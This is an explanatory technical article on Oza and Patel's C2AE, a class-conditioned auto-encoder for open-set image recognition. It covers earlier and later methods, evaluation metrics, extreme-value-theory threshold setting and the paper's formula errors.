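# Oza and Patel's C2AE, a class-conditioned auto-encoder for open-set recognition

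## Open-set recognition and the methods before C2AE

C2AE, short for class-conditioned auto-encoder, is an image-recognition method for settings in which some images belong to no class in the training data. Poojan Oza and Vishal M. Patel of Johns Hopkins University presented it in *C2AE* (2019), a paper at the computer-vision conference CVPR. The method sorts images from the training classes into those classes and rejects the others as unknown. A network reconstructs each image once under every class label, and the method rejects the image if none of the reconstructions is close to the original.

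An ordinary classifier has no way to reject anything. A network trained on k classes produces k numbers for each image, one activation $v_j$ per class, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities:

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{v_j}}{e^{v_1} + \dots + e^{v_k}}$$

A classifier's probabilities for the known classes add up to 1 whatever the image shows, and it picks the class with the largest probability. Oza and Patel use the example of a classifier trained on blue jays, seals, dogs and penguins, which will label a photograph of a horse as one of those four animals. Choosing among the k known classes with no option to reject is called closed-set classification. Open-set recognition means classifying images of the known classes while rejecting images of any other class. Open-set identification is the narrower task of deciding only whether an image belongs to a known class.

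Adding an "other" class to the training data helps only to a limited extent. Bendale and Boult (2015) point out in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* that one can collect examples of uninteresting things, but never of everything that might turn up.

The first formal definition of the problem came from Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, a 2013 journal paper. They worked with support vector machines, which separate classes by drawing a plane between them. Everything on the dog side of the plane counts as a dog, however far it lies from any dog in the training data, so a raccoon that falls on that side becomes a dog too. They named the region far from all training examples "open space" and defined the risk of labelling it as a ratio:

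$$\text{open space risk} = \frac{\operatorname{vol}(A \cap O)}{\operatorname{vol}(A \cap B)}$$

Here vol means volume, A is the region that the classifier assigns to the known class, O is the open space, and B is a large ball containing both O and the training examples of that class. The ratio is the share of A, within the ball, that lies in open space. A good open-set method keeps this ratio low while making few errors on the training data. The definition does not specify how to measure "far" or in which space, and later methods differ largely in these choices.

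### A score and a threshold

Many open-set methods compute a score for each image and compare it with a threshold. Oza and Patel ask what score would be good for separating known from unknown images, and where the threshold should lie. The second question is difficult because the training data contain no unknown images on which to test a threshold.

The simplest method returns the most probable class if its softmax probability exceeds a threshold δ, and "unknown" otherwise. This would work if unfamiliar images spread their probability thinly over all classes, but Bendale and Boult found that only a small fraction do. The survey *Learning and the Unknown* states the general objection as "uncertain is not unknown". Part of the problem is that softmax depends only on the differences between activations. An image with activations of 6, 2, 2 and 2 and one with activations of 1, −3, −3 and −3 both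 give the leading class a probability of about 0.95, although the network responds much more weakly to the second. Researchers have also built "fooling" images, which are unrecognizable to people but which networks label with near certainty.

Bendale and Boult's method, OpenMax, changes the score. It works on a trained network and starts from an image's activation vector, which consists of the activations before softmax.

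1. For each class, average the activation vectors of the training images that the network classifies correctly. The result is the class's mean activation vector.
2. Measure how far each of those images lies from the mean, and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances (the 20 largest, in their experiments). The Weibull comes from extreme value theory (EVT), the statistics of the tails of distributions. The fitted curve converts a distance into a probability that an image is an outlier for that class.
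3. For a new image, take the highest-scoring classes and multiply each activation by a weight $\omega_j$, which shrinks as the image moves away from that class's mean.
4. Add up what the weights removed, $\sum_j v_j(1-\omega_j)$, and treat the sum as the activation of an extra "unknown" class. Then apply softmax to all k+1 values.

Suppose the activation for "dog" is 10, and the image is far enough from the average dog that OpenMax gives it a weight of 0.3. The activation for "dog" drops to 3, and the other 7 is added to "unknown". OpenMax rejects the image if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a cut-off.

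OpenMax's advantage is that its score depends on distance from the training data. It is weaker on unknown classes that resemble known ones. A shark of an unfamiliar species can produce nearly the same activation vector as a known shark, and OpenMax will probably accept it. The method also doesn't determine the rejection threshold, so Bendale and Boult tune it, along with the number of tail distances, on training images plus a sample of open-set images. Fitting to more distances rejects more unknown images but also more known ones. OpenMax is still used, and *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025) applies it.

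### Manufacturing the unknowns

One way to address the lack of unknown training images is to generate them. Ge, Demyanov and colleagues (2017) did this in *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification*, which introduced G-OpenMax. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Their generator takes a class label as input. After training it, they fed it mixtures of labels, such as part 3 and part 4, and kept the images that an ordinary classifier failed to assign to the label with the largest share. They used these images as training examples for class k+1, then applied the OpenMax adjustment as before.

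When trained on the digits 2 to 7, the generator produced shapes resembling 8 and 9, which is close to ideal. On natural photographs it produced implausible blends, and Ge and colleagues saw no obvious improvement over OpenMax. They attributed this to the method's assumption that unknown classes share features with the known ones, which is true of handwritten symbols but much less so of the classes in a large photo collection.

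Neal, Olson and colleagues, in *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images* (2018), started from real images instead of mixed labels. Oza and Patel call this method OSRCI. An encoder E turns a training image x into a short code, and a generator G turns codes back into images. Gradient descent then looks for a code z that stays near the original but whose decoded image gets low activations $C_i$ for every known class:

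$$\min_z \; \|z - E(x)\|^2 + \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{C_i(G(z))}\Big)$$

The first term keeps the new image similar to a real one, and the second pushes it out of all the known classes. Neal and colleagues generated 6,400 such images, labelled them as class k+1 and trained a new classifier on the enlarged dataset. Their unknown-score is the probability of class k+1 minus the highest probability of any known class. Unlike G-OpenMax, the method also improved results on natural images, though only slightly.

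Oza and Patel object to these methods because each adjusts the softmax scores to both classify and reject, and a single score that does both well is very hard to find. They offer this as a judgement, and the earlier results support it only in part. Neal and colleagues found that their extra class did not reduce accuracy among the known classes, so using the scores for both tasks did not visibly hurt classification, though it may have hurt rejection. C2AE separates the two tasks by training the classifier first and then a decoder for rejection.

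### Scoring by reconstruction

An auto-encoder provides a different kind of score, the reconstruction error. Its encoder compresses an image into a short code, and its decoder rebuilds the image from that code. The reconstruction error is the distance between the original image and the rebuilt one, and training reduces it. The code is too small to hold every detail, so the network comes to rely on regularities in its training images. An image that lacks those regularities should therefore have a large error.

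Auto-encoders were already common in outlier detection, where the task is to find unusual items without distinguishing between classes. Their weakness is that ordinary training teaches them to reconstruct familiar images well but does nothing to make them reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly. They also depend on the decoder being able to reconstruct familiar images. The *OpenGAN poster*, which presents a later open-set method, reports that reconstruction-based methods work poorly on high-resolution images for this reason.

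Patel had used reconstruction for open-set recognition before, without a deep network. In *Sparse Representation-based Open Set Recognition* (2017), Zhang and Patel write a test image as a weighted sum of as few training images as possible. They then rebuild the image from each class's part of the sum alone and choose the class with the smallest reconstruction error. For an image of a 9, the training 9s have nearly all the weight, so the error for class 9 (the matched error) is low and the errors for the other classes are high. For an unknown image, every class has a little of the weight. The smallest error tends to be larger than it is for known images, and the sum of the other errors follows a different distribution.

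Zhang and Patel fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, another tool of extreme value theory, to the upper tail of the matched errors and to the lower tail of the summed non-matched errors. They then combined the two probabilities into one rejection score. On a dataset of faces, removing the non-matched part made performance much worse. C2AE keeps the pairing of matched with non-matched errors and the Pareto tails, but not the linear model, which Zhang and Patel expected to fail under extreme changes of pose, lighting or resolution. In the older method, the weight on the non-matched part depends on how many unknown classes the test contains, which is hard to defend outside a laboratory.

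Yoshihashi, You and colleagues (2018) introduced CROSR in *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition*, which appeared at the same CVPR as C2AE. They argued that activation vectors are a poor basis for OpenMax because training for classification preserves what separates the known classes but loses other information about the image. CROSR therefore trains one network to both classify and reconstruct images. It joins the activation vector to compressed codes from several layers of the network and measures the distance to each class's mean in this larger space. The decoder is used only during training, to make the codes informative, so reconstruction error plays no part in the decision.

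*Deep CNN-based Multi-task Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (Oza and Patel, March 2019) used the reconstruction error itself to reject unknown images. Its network, MLOSR, has one encoder feeding both a classifier and a decoder, and training minimises an equally weighted sum of the classification and reconstruction losses. A Pareto distribution fitted to the largest errors on known images then determines which test images to reject. In a test on photographs of 100 household objects, 15 of them known, replacing the softmax score with reconstruction error improved results. Sharing the encoder and fitting the Pareto distribution each improved them further.

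MLOSR still has no estimate of how large the reconstruction errors on unknown images will be, because it models only known images. Its decoder also does not take a class label. C2AE changes both by giving the decoder a label and training it with wrong labels as well as right ones. The *C2AE* paper cites neither CROSR nor MLOSR.

### AUROC, F-measure and openness

Most comparisons between these methods use two measures. One is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a random unknown image gets a higher unknown-score than a random known one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Neal and colleagues chose it because it needs no threshold. They argued that measures tied to one threshold mix a model's quality with arbitrary calibration. But AUROC evaluates only the score, so a method can have an excellent AUROC and no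 usable way of setting its cut-off. It also doesn't measure whether known images are assigned to the right class.

The F-measure does depend on the threshold. It combines precision, TP/(TP+FP), with recall, TP/(TP+FN), where TP, FP and FN count true positives, false positives and false negatives:

$$F = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Papers define true positives, false positives and false negatives differently. For Bendale and Boult, a true positive is a known image that the system labels correctly, a false positive is a known image that it labels incorrectly, and a false negative is an unknown image that it accepts. With 80 true positives, 10 false positives and 30 false negatives, the F-measure is 0.8. Yoshihashi and colleagues instead treat "unknown" as one more class and average the F-measure over all classes, so their scores can't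 be compared with Bendale and Boult's.

The choice of threshold remains contentious. In *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement* (2024), Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues criticize recent evaluations for tuning thresholds on the test set. They propose a measure that requires choosing the threshold beforehand, on separate data that includes stand-ins for the unknowns.

Openness describes the difficulty of a test, not the quality of a method. Scheirer and colleagues defined it as

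$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times N_{\text{train}}}{N_{\text{test}} + N_{\text{target}}}}$$

where $N_{\text{train}}$ is the number of classes in training, $N_{\text{test}}$ the number that appear in the test, and $N_{\text{target}}$ the number the system must recognise. It is 0 when the test holds no unknown classes, and the square root makes it climb gradually as their number grows. Take a dataset of ten classes with six known. Then $N_{\text{train}}$ and $N_{\text{target}}$ are both 6, $N_{\text{test}}$ is 10, and openness is 1 − √(12/16), or 13.4%.

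Other papers give 22.5% for the same setting. They use 1 − √(K/M), with K known classes out of M in the test, and 1 − √(6/10) is 0.225. This version is older than C2AE: Neal and colleagues used it in the very paper whose test protocol Oza and Patel follow. *Open-Set Recognition Using Intra-Class Splitting* (2019) uses it too, while *Open-set Recognition via Augmentation-based Similarity Learning* (2022) keeps the original. For the class counts in C2AE's AUROC tests, the two formulas give:

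| Known classes | Unknown classes | Scheirer and colleagues' formula | 1 − √(K/M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| 4 | 10 | 33.3% | 46.5% |
| 4 | 50 | 62.9% | 72.8% |
| 20 | 180 | 57.4% | 68.4% |

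## Training the classifier first and the class-conditioned decoder second

C2AE handles classification and rejection in two separate training stages. In stage 1, an encoder F and a classifier C learn to sort images into the k known classes, as in any ordinary image-recognition network. The encoder turns an image into a short code, here called a latent vector, and the classifier converts that vector into k probabilities. Oza and Patel train both networks by minimising the cross-entropy over batches of N images:

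$$L_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\big(-\log q_i\big)$$

Here $q_i$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the true class of image $i$. An image adds 0.11 to the sum if $q_i$ is 0.9, and 2.30 if $q_i$ is 0.1.

In stage 2, Oza and Patel freeze the encoder and the classifier and train a decoder to reconstruct images. Learning to reject therefore cannot change the classifier's predictions. The finished system may reject a dog that the classifier labelled correctly, but it will never relabel the dog as a seal. In Oza and Patel's earlier method, MLOSR, the encoder learns from the classification and reconstruction losses at once, so a change that improves reconstruction can make classification worse.

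### How the label reaches the decoder

In stage 2 the decoder receives a latent vector and a class label. The label for class j is a label condition vector $l_j$ with k entries, where the entry in position j is +1 and all others are −1.

The label acts on the latent vector through FiLM, short for feature-wise linear modulation. Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017) introduced the technique in *FiLM* to answer questions about images. One part of their network processes the question and outputs a scale and a shift for each image feature in another part. In C2AE the label takes the place of the question:

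$$\gamma_j = H_\gamma(l_j), \qquad \beta_j = H_\beta(l_j), \qquad z_{l_j} = \gamma_j \odot z + \beta_j$$

The latent vector z comes from the frozen encoder, and ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. $H_\gamma$ and $H_\beta$ are networks that each have one fully connected layer and output a vector of the same length as z.

Take three classes and a latent vector of two numbers, z = (2, 3). Suppose that for a label vector (a, b, c) the two layers compute γ = (a − c, −b) and β = (c, a). Then the three labels give:

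| Label | $l_j$ | γ | β | γ ⊙ z + β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | (1, −1, −1) | (2, 1) | (−1, 1) | (3, 4) |
| Class 2 | (−1, 1, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, −4) |
| Class 3 | (−1, −1, 1) | (−2, 1) | (1, −1) | (−3, 2) |

The decoder receives the same image as three different vectors. Under the label for class 2, the first entry is −1 whatever the image shows, because γ has multiplied the original number by zero. Scaling can therefore remove information the decoder needs. Appending the label to the latent vector would be simpler, but Perez and colleagues point out that appending a condition to the input of a fully connected layer only shifts the features.

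Since there are only k label vectors, the two layers work as a lookup table with one γ and one β per class. All classes share the same decoder.

### Right labels and wrong labels

During stage 2 the decoder processes each training image twice, once with its true label (a match) and once with a wrong label picked at random (a non-match). For an input image X, the two passes have these errors:

$$E_m = \|X - G(z_m)\|_1, \qquad E_{nm} = \|X' - G(z_{nm})\|_1$$

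G is the decoder, $z_m$ and $z_{nm}$ are the latent vectors after FiLM applies the true label and a wrong label, respectively, and the bars stand for the sum of absolute pixel differences. Averaging each error over a batch gives the match loss $L_m$ and the non-match loss $L_{nm}$. With the true label, the decoder must rebuild the input. With a wrong label, its target is $X'$, a training image of another class. For example, if the input is a photograph of a dog, the target is that same photograph when the label is "dog", but might be a picture of a seal when the label is "seal". Oza and Patel require the target to come from a different class than the input, but don't specify that it must belong to the class the wrong label names.

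Training minimises a weighted sum of the match and non-match losses, $\alpha L_m + (1-\alpha)L_{nm}$, with α = 0.9, so a unit of match loss counts nine times as much as a unit of non-match loss. The updates change only the decoder and the two label layers.

The decoder cannot predict the non-match target, because its input contains no information about which image the training procedure picked. In principle, the output with the smallest expected loss is therefore the pixel-wise median of the possible targets. For varied photographs, this median is a blurry image with little relation to the input.

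C2AE's encoder is trained independently of its decoder, but the decoder learns from that particular encoder's latent vectors, so a different encoder would require a new decoder. *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* (2026), a paper on spotting new classes in data streams, describes the two as trained independently, which is accurate only for the encoder.

### Wrong labels as a substitute for unknown images

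Oza and Patel use wrong labels to imitate the unknown images that the training data lack. When the classifier for blue jays, seals, dogs and penguins receives a photograph of a horse, all four labels are wrong, so every decoding resembles a non-match and every reconstruction should be poor. A photograph of a dog has one right label, and the reconstruction under that label should be good. C2AE therefore rejects an image if its smallest reconstruction error across the labels reaches a threshold, which it derives from the match and non-match errors on training images.

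Non-match training only partly imitates unknown inputs. A non-match combines a familiar latent vector with a wrong label, whereas a horse may produce a latent vector unlike any in training, and the loss doesn't determine what the decoder does with such a vector. The encoder might also give the horse nearly the same latent vector as a dog, in which case the decoder would output a dog-like picture under the label "dog". C2AE could still reject the horse, because it compares that picture with the original pixel by pixel. OpenMax can't make this comparison because it uses only activations.

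An unknown image with little detail is a harder case, since a bland reconstruction may come close to it under any label. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, warn of a similar problem in diffusion models, which learn to recover clean images from noisy ones. These models may reconstruct unfamiliar images as well as familiar ones, or better, so *DUO* adds a second score based on the sensitivity of the model's internal features. Its method is unsupervised and has no equivalent of C2AE's wrong-label training, so this doesn't show how often C2AE fails in the same way.

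### Background pixels and the gaps between classes

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Class-Specific Semantic Reconstruction for Open Set Recognition*, raise two objections to open-set methods that use auto-encoders, among which they count C2AE. The first is that to reconstruct pixels, the encoder has to preserve background that is irrelevant to the class, such as grass and sky, alongside the features that distinguish the classes. They argue that this harms classification.

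This criticism doesn't apply to C2AE, because its encoder learns only from the classification loss. Huang and colleagues themselves acknowledge that freezing the encoder can preserve accuracy among the known classes. But background may still interfere with rejection, because the reconstruction error counts every pixel. If dogs are a known class, a dog in a cluttered street could have a larger error than an unknown animal against a plain sky.

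Even when reconstruction does shape the encoder, its effect on classification varies. ReTA, the method Yan, Yi and colleagues (2024) present in *Reject Threshold Adaptation for Open-Set Model Attribution of Deepfake Audio*, identifies which speech-synthesis system produced a fake recording. It keeps C2AE's matches and non-matches, with a recording from another class as the non-match target, but trains the encoder, classifier and decoder together. Among known systems, it was less accurate than an ordinary softmax classifier on clean recordings (96.8% against 97.8%) but more accurate on compressed ones (81.6% against 79.7%).

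The second objection is that an unknown image that falls between the known classes can get a low reconstruction error. The images a decoder can produce form a continuous surface, or manifold, and a single surface that fits several classes will also cover some of the gaps between them. C2AE is less prone to this than a plain auto-encoder because each label gives the decoder a different surface, but its losses contain no term that directly keeps those surfaces out of the gaps.

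Huang and colleagues' own method, CSSR, gives each class a small auto-encoder that rebuilds features instead of pixels. A backbone network first turns the image into feature vectors z, one for each region. The auto-encoder $A_i$ for class i compresses each vector to 64 numbers and expands it again, with an error of $d_i = \|z - A_i(z)\|_1$. These errors take the place of the usual activations:

$$p(i) = \frac{e^{-c\,d_i}}{\sum_j e^{-c\,d_j}}$$

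The constant c is 0.1 in their experiments. With three classes and errors of 10, 40 and 50, the first class gets a probability of 0.94. CSSR averages these probabilities over the image's regions and trains the backbone and all the auto-encoders together with cross-entropy. Raising the true class's probability requires lowering its error relative to the others, so one loss serves the purpose of both C2AE's match and non-match losses. On CIFAR10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, CSSR classified 95.3% of images correctly, compared with 95.1% for Huang and colleagues' baseline.

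Reconstructing features instead of pixels can give an unknown image a low error, because unknown images tend to activate the features only weakly and weak features are easy to rebuild. Huang and colleagues correct for this by dividing the error by the square of the features' total magnitude. In most of their experiments, they also add two scores based on which features each class normally activates. CSSR's results therefore don't isolate the effect of reconstructing features rather than pixels. CSSR also adds about 60 million parameters for 1,000 classes, while C2AE's decoder needs only one more γ and β for each additional class.

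### What a frozen encoder discards

Huang and colleagues have the opposite worry about C2AE, that an encoder trained only to tell classes apart can discard everything else, such as a dog's pose or the colour of the floor. Because the encoder is frozen in stage 2, the decoder can't rebuild those details even with the right label. Reconstruction errors under the right label would then rise towards those under wrong labels, making the two harder to separate.

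For its tests on small images, C2AE uses networks similar to those of Neal and colleagues, whose encoder ends in 100 numbers, according to *Hybrid Models for Open Set Recognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020). A CIFAR10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. If C2AE kept that final layer, its encoder compresses each image to 100 numbers, and its decoder has to rebuild all 3,072 values from those numbers and a label.

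Zhang and colleagues tested a frozen encoder against a jointly trained one, though in a different system. Their method, OpenHybrid, feeds the encoder's output z to a classifier and to a flow, an invertible network D that maps z to a simple distribution such as a bell curve. The flow assigns each image a density:

$$\log p(x) = \log p\big(D(z)\big) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial D(z)}{\partial z}\right|$$

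The first term is large when D(z) falls in a common part of the simple distribution, and the second corrects for how much D stretches or squeezes the space around z. OpenHybrid rejects an image if its density is below a threshold based on the lowest density among the training images. Normally, the classification and density losses train the encoder together. For the comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained the encoder and classifier first, froze them, and then trained the flow. They report these F-scores:

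| Dataset | Frozen encoder | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.847 | 0.942 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.842 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 0.791 | 0.865 |

Joint training scored at least 0.07 higher on all three datasets, which counts against the order of training that C2AE uses. But the flow doesn't rebuild any pixels, so lost image detail may not explain the gap. Joint training also lets the encoder arrange its latent vectors to suit the flow. Zhang and colleagues used the same threshold adjustment for every dataset, which may have affected the F-scores. MLOSR also gives some support to joint training, since sharing the encoder improved Oza and Patel's results on household objects. Neither experiment trained C2AE with an unfrozen encoder.

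Another option is to keep the encoder frozen but pass more of its information to the decoder. *Conditional Reconstruction for Open-set Semantic Segmentation* (Nunes, Pereira and colleagues, 2022) does this with CoReSeg, an adaptation of C2AE that classifies every pixel of an aerial image and rejects pixels of unknown classes. CoReSeg conditions the decoder on a mask with one class per pixel instead of a single label. Each decoder layer also receives the feature maps from the corresponding encoder layer, which retain more spatial detail than the encoder's final output.

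The extra detail could let the decoder copy the image and ignore the mask. Nunes and colleagues train with wrong masks to prevent this, but the loss printed in their paper compares both reconstructions with the input image. If the second term has a positive weight, minimising the loss would train the decoder to reconstruct the input well even under a wrong mask, which is the opposite of the stated aim. C2AE avoids this problem by using an image of another class as the non-match target.

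### Class-conditioned reconstruction in 2025 and 2026

Recent work uses class labels mostly with diffusion models. *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers* (2025) describes how to classify an image by adding noise, removing it under each class label, and choosing the label with the smallest average error. C2AE also decodes under every label, but it uses the errors only for rejection, and its classifier chooses the class.

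*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) keeps C2AE's order of training. It takes an encoder already trained for classification and trains a class-conditioned diffusion model on the encoder's features. The score is a likelihood rather than a pixel error, so the model doesn't need image details that the encoder has discarded.

The most similar recent method, from *Diffusion-Based Multi-Class Normality for OOD Detection* (Atoki, Tkachenko and colleagues, 2026), detects counterfeit products. Manufacturers print a fine black-and-white pattern on a product, and copying it leaves slight traces. A diffusion model is trained on authentic prints from two printers, each labeled with its printer. Given a new print, the method selects the printer label that fits best, reconstructs the pattern's digital template under that label, and rejects the print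 if the error is too large. To stop the model from copying the template, Atoki and colleagues hide half of it in a checkerboard pattern, measure the error only on the hidden half, and then repeat with the other half. With a threshold set using only authentic prints, the method accepted 1.0% of counterfeits and rejected 10.1% of authentic prints. Its training uses only true labels, so it has no counterpart to C2AE's non-match loss.

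## Setting the threshold from reconstruction errors and rejecting unknowns

After stage 2, C2AE still needs a threshold τ for the reconstruction error. To set it, Oza and Patel run every training image through the finished network once as a match and once as a non-match. The match error keeps its formula from stage 2. The non-match error now measures the distance from the input X instead of from an image of another class, as it will at test time:

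$$r_{nm} = \|X - G(z_{nm})\|_1$$

A training set of 10,000 images therefore gives 10,000 match errors and 10,000 non-match errors.

The non-match errors approximate the errors of unknown images. Most of them should be larger than the match errors, but the largest match errors usually exceed the smallest non-match errors. The best threshold τ lies in this overlap, because raising τ up to the overlap accepts more known images and no non-matches, while raising it beyond the overlap's upper end only accepts more non-matches. If the two sets don't overlap, any threshold in the gap separates them.

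### Fitting a curve to each tail

Only the right tail of the match errors and the left tail of the non-match errors matter for the threshold. Few training images fall there, so simple counts are unreliable. If three images in 10,000 have a match error above some value, the true rate could easily be half or double that. C2AE therefore fits a smooth curve to each tail.

The curve comes from a theorem of extreme value theory named after Pickands, Balkema and de Haan. Take a high starting point u and look only at the values above it. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts w by which these values exceed u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

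$$G(w) = \begin{cases} 1 - \left(1 + \dfrac{\zeta w}{\mu}\right)^{-1/\zeta} & \text{if } \zeta \neq 0 \\[2mm] 1 - e^{-w/\mu} & \text{if } \zeta = 0 \end{cases}$$

G(w) is the probability that an excess is at most w. The scale μ controls how quickly the tail thins out. The tail is exponential when the shape ζ is 0, longer when ζ is positive, and stops at w = −μ/ζ when ζ is negative.

In the C2AE paper, both exponents lack their minus signs. At ζ = 0 the printed formula becomes $1 - e^{w/\mu}$, which is negative for every positive w and so cannot be a probability. Oza and Patel's MLOSR paper, from a month earlier, has the same error. The exponent is correct in Zhang and Patel and in Vignotto and Engelke's *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification* (2018), so this is probably a typo that carried over from one paper to the next.

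The theorem describes unusually large values, but the non-match tail consists of unusually small errors. Oza and Patel therefore negate every non-match error, so the smallest errors become the largest values, and then fit the curve as before.

The starting point u requires a compromise. If it is too low, the tail includes ordinary errors that the theorem doesn't cover, and if it is too high, too few errors remain for a good fit. MLOSR avoids the question by fixing the tail size at 20 in every experiment. C2AE uses the mean excess function, the average amount by which values above u exceed it:

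$$e(u) = E[\,W - u \mid W > u\,]$$

If the errors above 0.10 are 0.12, 0.14, 0.16 and 0.18, then e(0.10), the average excess over 0.10, is 0.05. For a generalized Pareto tail with ζ below 1, e(u) is a straight line, which is flat in the exponential case. The tail can therefore start where a plot of e(u) against u becomes straight. Oza and Patel adapt an algorithm for finding this point from earlier work on verifying the users of mobile devices. They then estimate ζ and μ by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed tail most probable.

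The survey *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) objects that extreme value theory provides no principled way to choose the size of the tail. The mean excess function only partly addresses this, because its plot becomes noisy at high values of u, where few errors remain, so someone still has to judge whether the plot is straight enough.

### Choosing the threshold

C2AE can make two kinds of error when deciding whether an image is known: it can reject a known image or accept an unknown one. Their combined probability depends on $p_u$, the assumed share of unknown images at test time:

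$$P_{\text{error}}(\tau) = (1-p_u)\, s_m\,\big[1 - G_m(\tau - u_m)\big] + p_u\, s_{nm}\,\big[1 - G_{nm}(u_{nm} - \tau)\big]$$

Here $u_m$ and $u_{nm}$ are the points where the match and non-match tails start, and $s_m$ and $s_{nm}$ are the shares of reconstruction errors in those tails. The formula holds for thresholds τ between $u_m$ and $u_{nm}$. C2AE tries values of τ across the overlap and keeps the one with the lowest $P_{\text{error}}$.

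Oza and Patel's printed formula differs slightly, giving the probability of accepting an unknown image as $P_{nm}(-r < -\tau)$. That is the probability of an error above τ, which leads to a correct rejection, so the inequality should be −r > −τ. Taken literally, their version would make both terms shrink as τ grows, and the best threshold would always be the highest one allowed. Their next line uses $1 - G_{nm}$, which is the right kind of quantity, so the slip may not have affected their experiments. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) repeats the reversed inequality.

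The printed formula also omits the shares $s_m$ and $s_{nm}$. A fitted Pareto curve gives probabilities only for errors already in the tail, so to get the probability for any image, one must multiply by the share of errors in the tail.

Suppose that both tails are exponential with a scale of 0.05. The match tail holds the 10% of match errors above 0.10, and the non-match tail holds the 10% of non-match errors below 0.30. Then:

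$$P_{\text{error}}(\tau) = (1-p_u)\times 0.1\,e^{-(\tau-0.10)/0.05} + p_u \times 0.1\,e^{-(0.30-\tau)/0.05}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\tau = 0.20 + 0.025 \ln\frac{1-p_u}{p_u}$. Two values of $p_u$ lead to these results:

| $p_u$ | τ | Known images rejected | Non-matches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.235 | 0.7% | 2.7% |

If unknown images are rarer, wrongly rejecting known ones accounts for more of the total error, so the threshold rises.

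In this example the tail shares are equal, so omitting them would not change τ. If the match tail held 20% of the match errors and the non-match tail held 5% of the non-match errors, the best threshold at $p_u$ = 0.5 would be 0.235, but a calculation without the shares would still give 0.20.

### Testing an image with k-inference

Oza and Patel call their test procedure k-inference, because it decodes each image once for each of the k known classes:

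1. The classifier picks the most probable class as the provisional label.
2. The decoder reconstructs the image under each label in turn, and C2AE records the k errors.
3. C2AE compares the smallest of the k errors with τ. If it is below τ, the image keeps its provisional label. Otherwise C2AE rejects the image as unknown.

Suppose the known classes are dogs, seals and penguins, and an image has reconstruction errors of 0.31, 0.22 and 0.29 under those labels. C2AE compares the smallest error, 0.22, with the threshold, so it rejects the image at a threshold of 0.20 and accepts it at 0.235.

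C2AE labels an accepted image with the class the classifier chose. If the classifier chose "dog", the output here is "dog", even though the "seal" label gives the lowest reconstruction error and the error under "dog", 0.31, would fail the test by itself. C2AE doesn't check whether the classifier and the decoder agree.

The encoder runs once per image, but the decoder runs once for each known class, so an image needs 1,000 decodings with 1,000 known classes. MLOSR decodes each image only once. Oza and Patel acknowledge the longer test time as a drawback of C2AE.

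### Where the training errors can mislead

C2AE sets its threshold from match and non-match errors measured on the same images that trained the decoder, which has probably learned to reconstruct those images better than new ones. If so, new images of known classes will tend to have larger errors than the measured match errors, and C2AE will reject more of them than the formula predicts. Zhang and Patel guarded against this in their older method by repeatedly setting aside 20% of each class's training images, using the other 80% to reconstruct them, and collecting only the errors from those reconstructions.

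Another mismatch makes C2AE accept too many unknown images. The non-match set contains one error per training image, computed under one random wrong label, but at test time C2AE uses the smallest of k errors. In the worked example at τ = 0.20, a single non-match error has a 1.4% chance of falling below the threshold. With six known classes and independent errors, the smallest of the six would fall below it about 8% of the time. Errors for the same image are probably correlated, which would make the real figure lower.

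Oza and Patel use two histogram plots to argue that non-match errors resemble the errors of real unknowns. One shows match and non-match errors from training, and the other shows errors on known and unknown test images. The plots look similar, and Oza and Patel conclude that the training errors approximate the test errors well. But both plots come from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where the unknown images are also digits photographed on buildings. These differ from the known images much less than a horse differs from a penguin, so the comparison doesn't establish that the resemblance holds for varied photographs.

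Kapka (2020), in *ID-Conditioned Auto-Encoder for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, adapts C2AE to try to detect machine faults from sound recordings, treating individual machines of one type as the classes. He expects the errors of faulty recordings to fall between the match and non-match errors, and illustrates this with recordings of valves. If unknown images behaved the same way, more of them would pass the threshold than C2AE's formula predicts. However, such intermediate errors are more likely in Kapka's setting than in C2AE's, because a faulty valve still sounds much like a working one, and because his decoder must output a constant instead of another recording when given a wrong label.

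Vignotto and Engelke make a broader objection to a different method, the extreme value machine, which evaluates a new point partly by the distances between known classes. They argue that these distances carry no information about unknown classes, which may lie closer to a known class than any other known class does. The same argument applies to C2AE's non-match errors, since these also come entirely from known images.

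Vignotto and Engelke note that statisticians usually set such thresholds by fixing the share of known items they are willing to reject. In the worked example, a limit of 1% gives τ = 0.215. This approach doesn't need non-match errors or a value for $p_u$, but it doesn't estimate how many unknown images will be accepted as known.

### The assumed share of unknown images

$p_u$ cannot be estimated from training data because it describes the images that will arrive later. In an experiment on face photographs, Oza and Patel set it to half the openness, reasoning that unknown images become more likely as openness grows. But calculating openness requires the number of unknown classes in the test, which a system in use would not have. W-SVM, an earlier open-set method built on support vector machines, had also used half the openness, directly as a rejection threshold. *Recent Advances in Open Set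 Recognition* criticizes that choice because openness is usually unknown.

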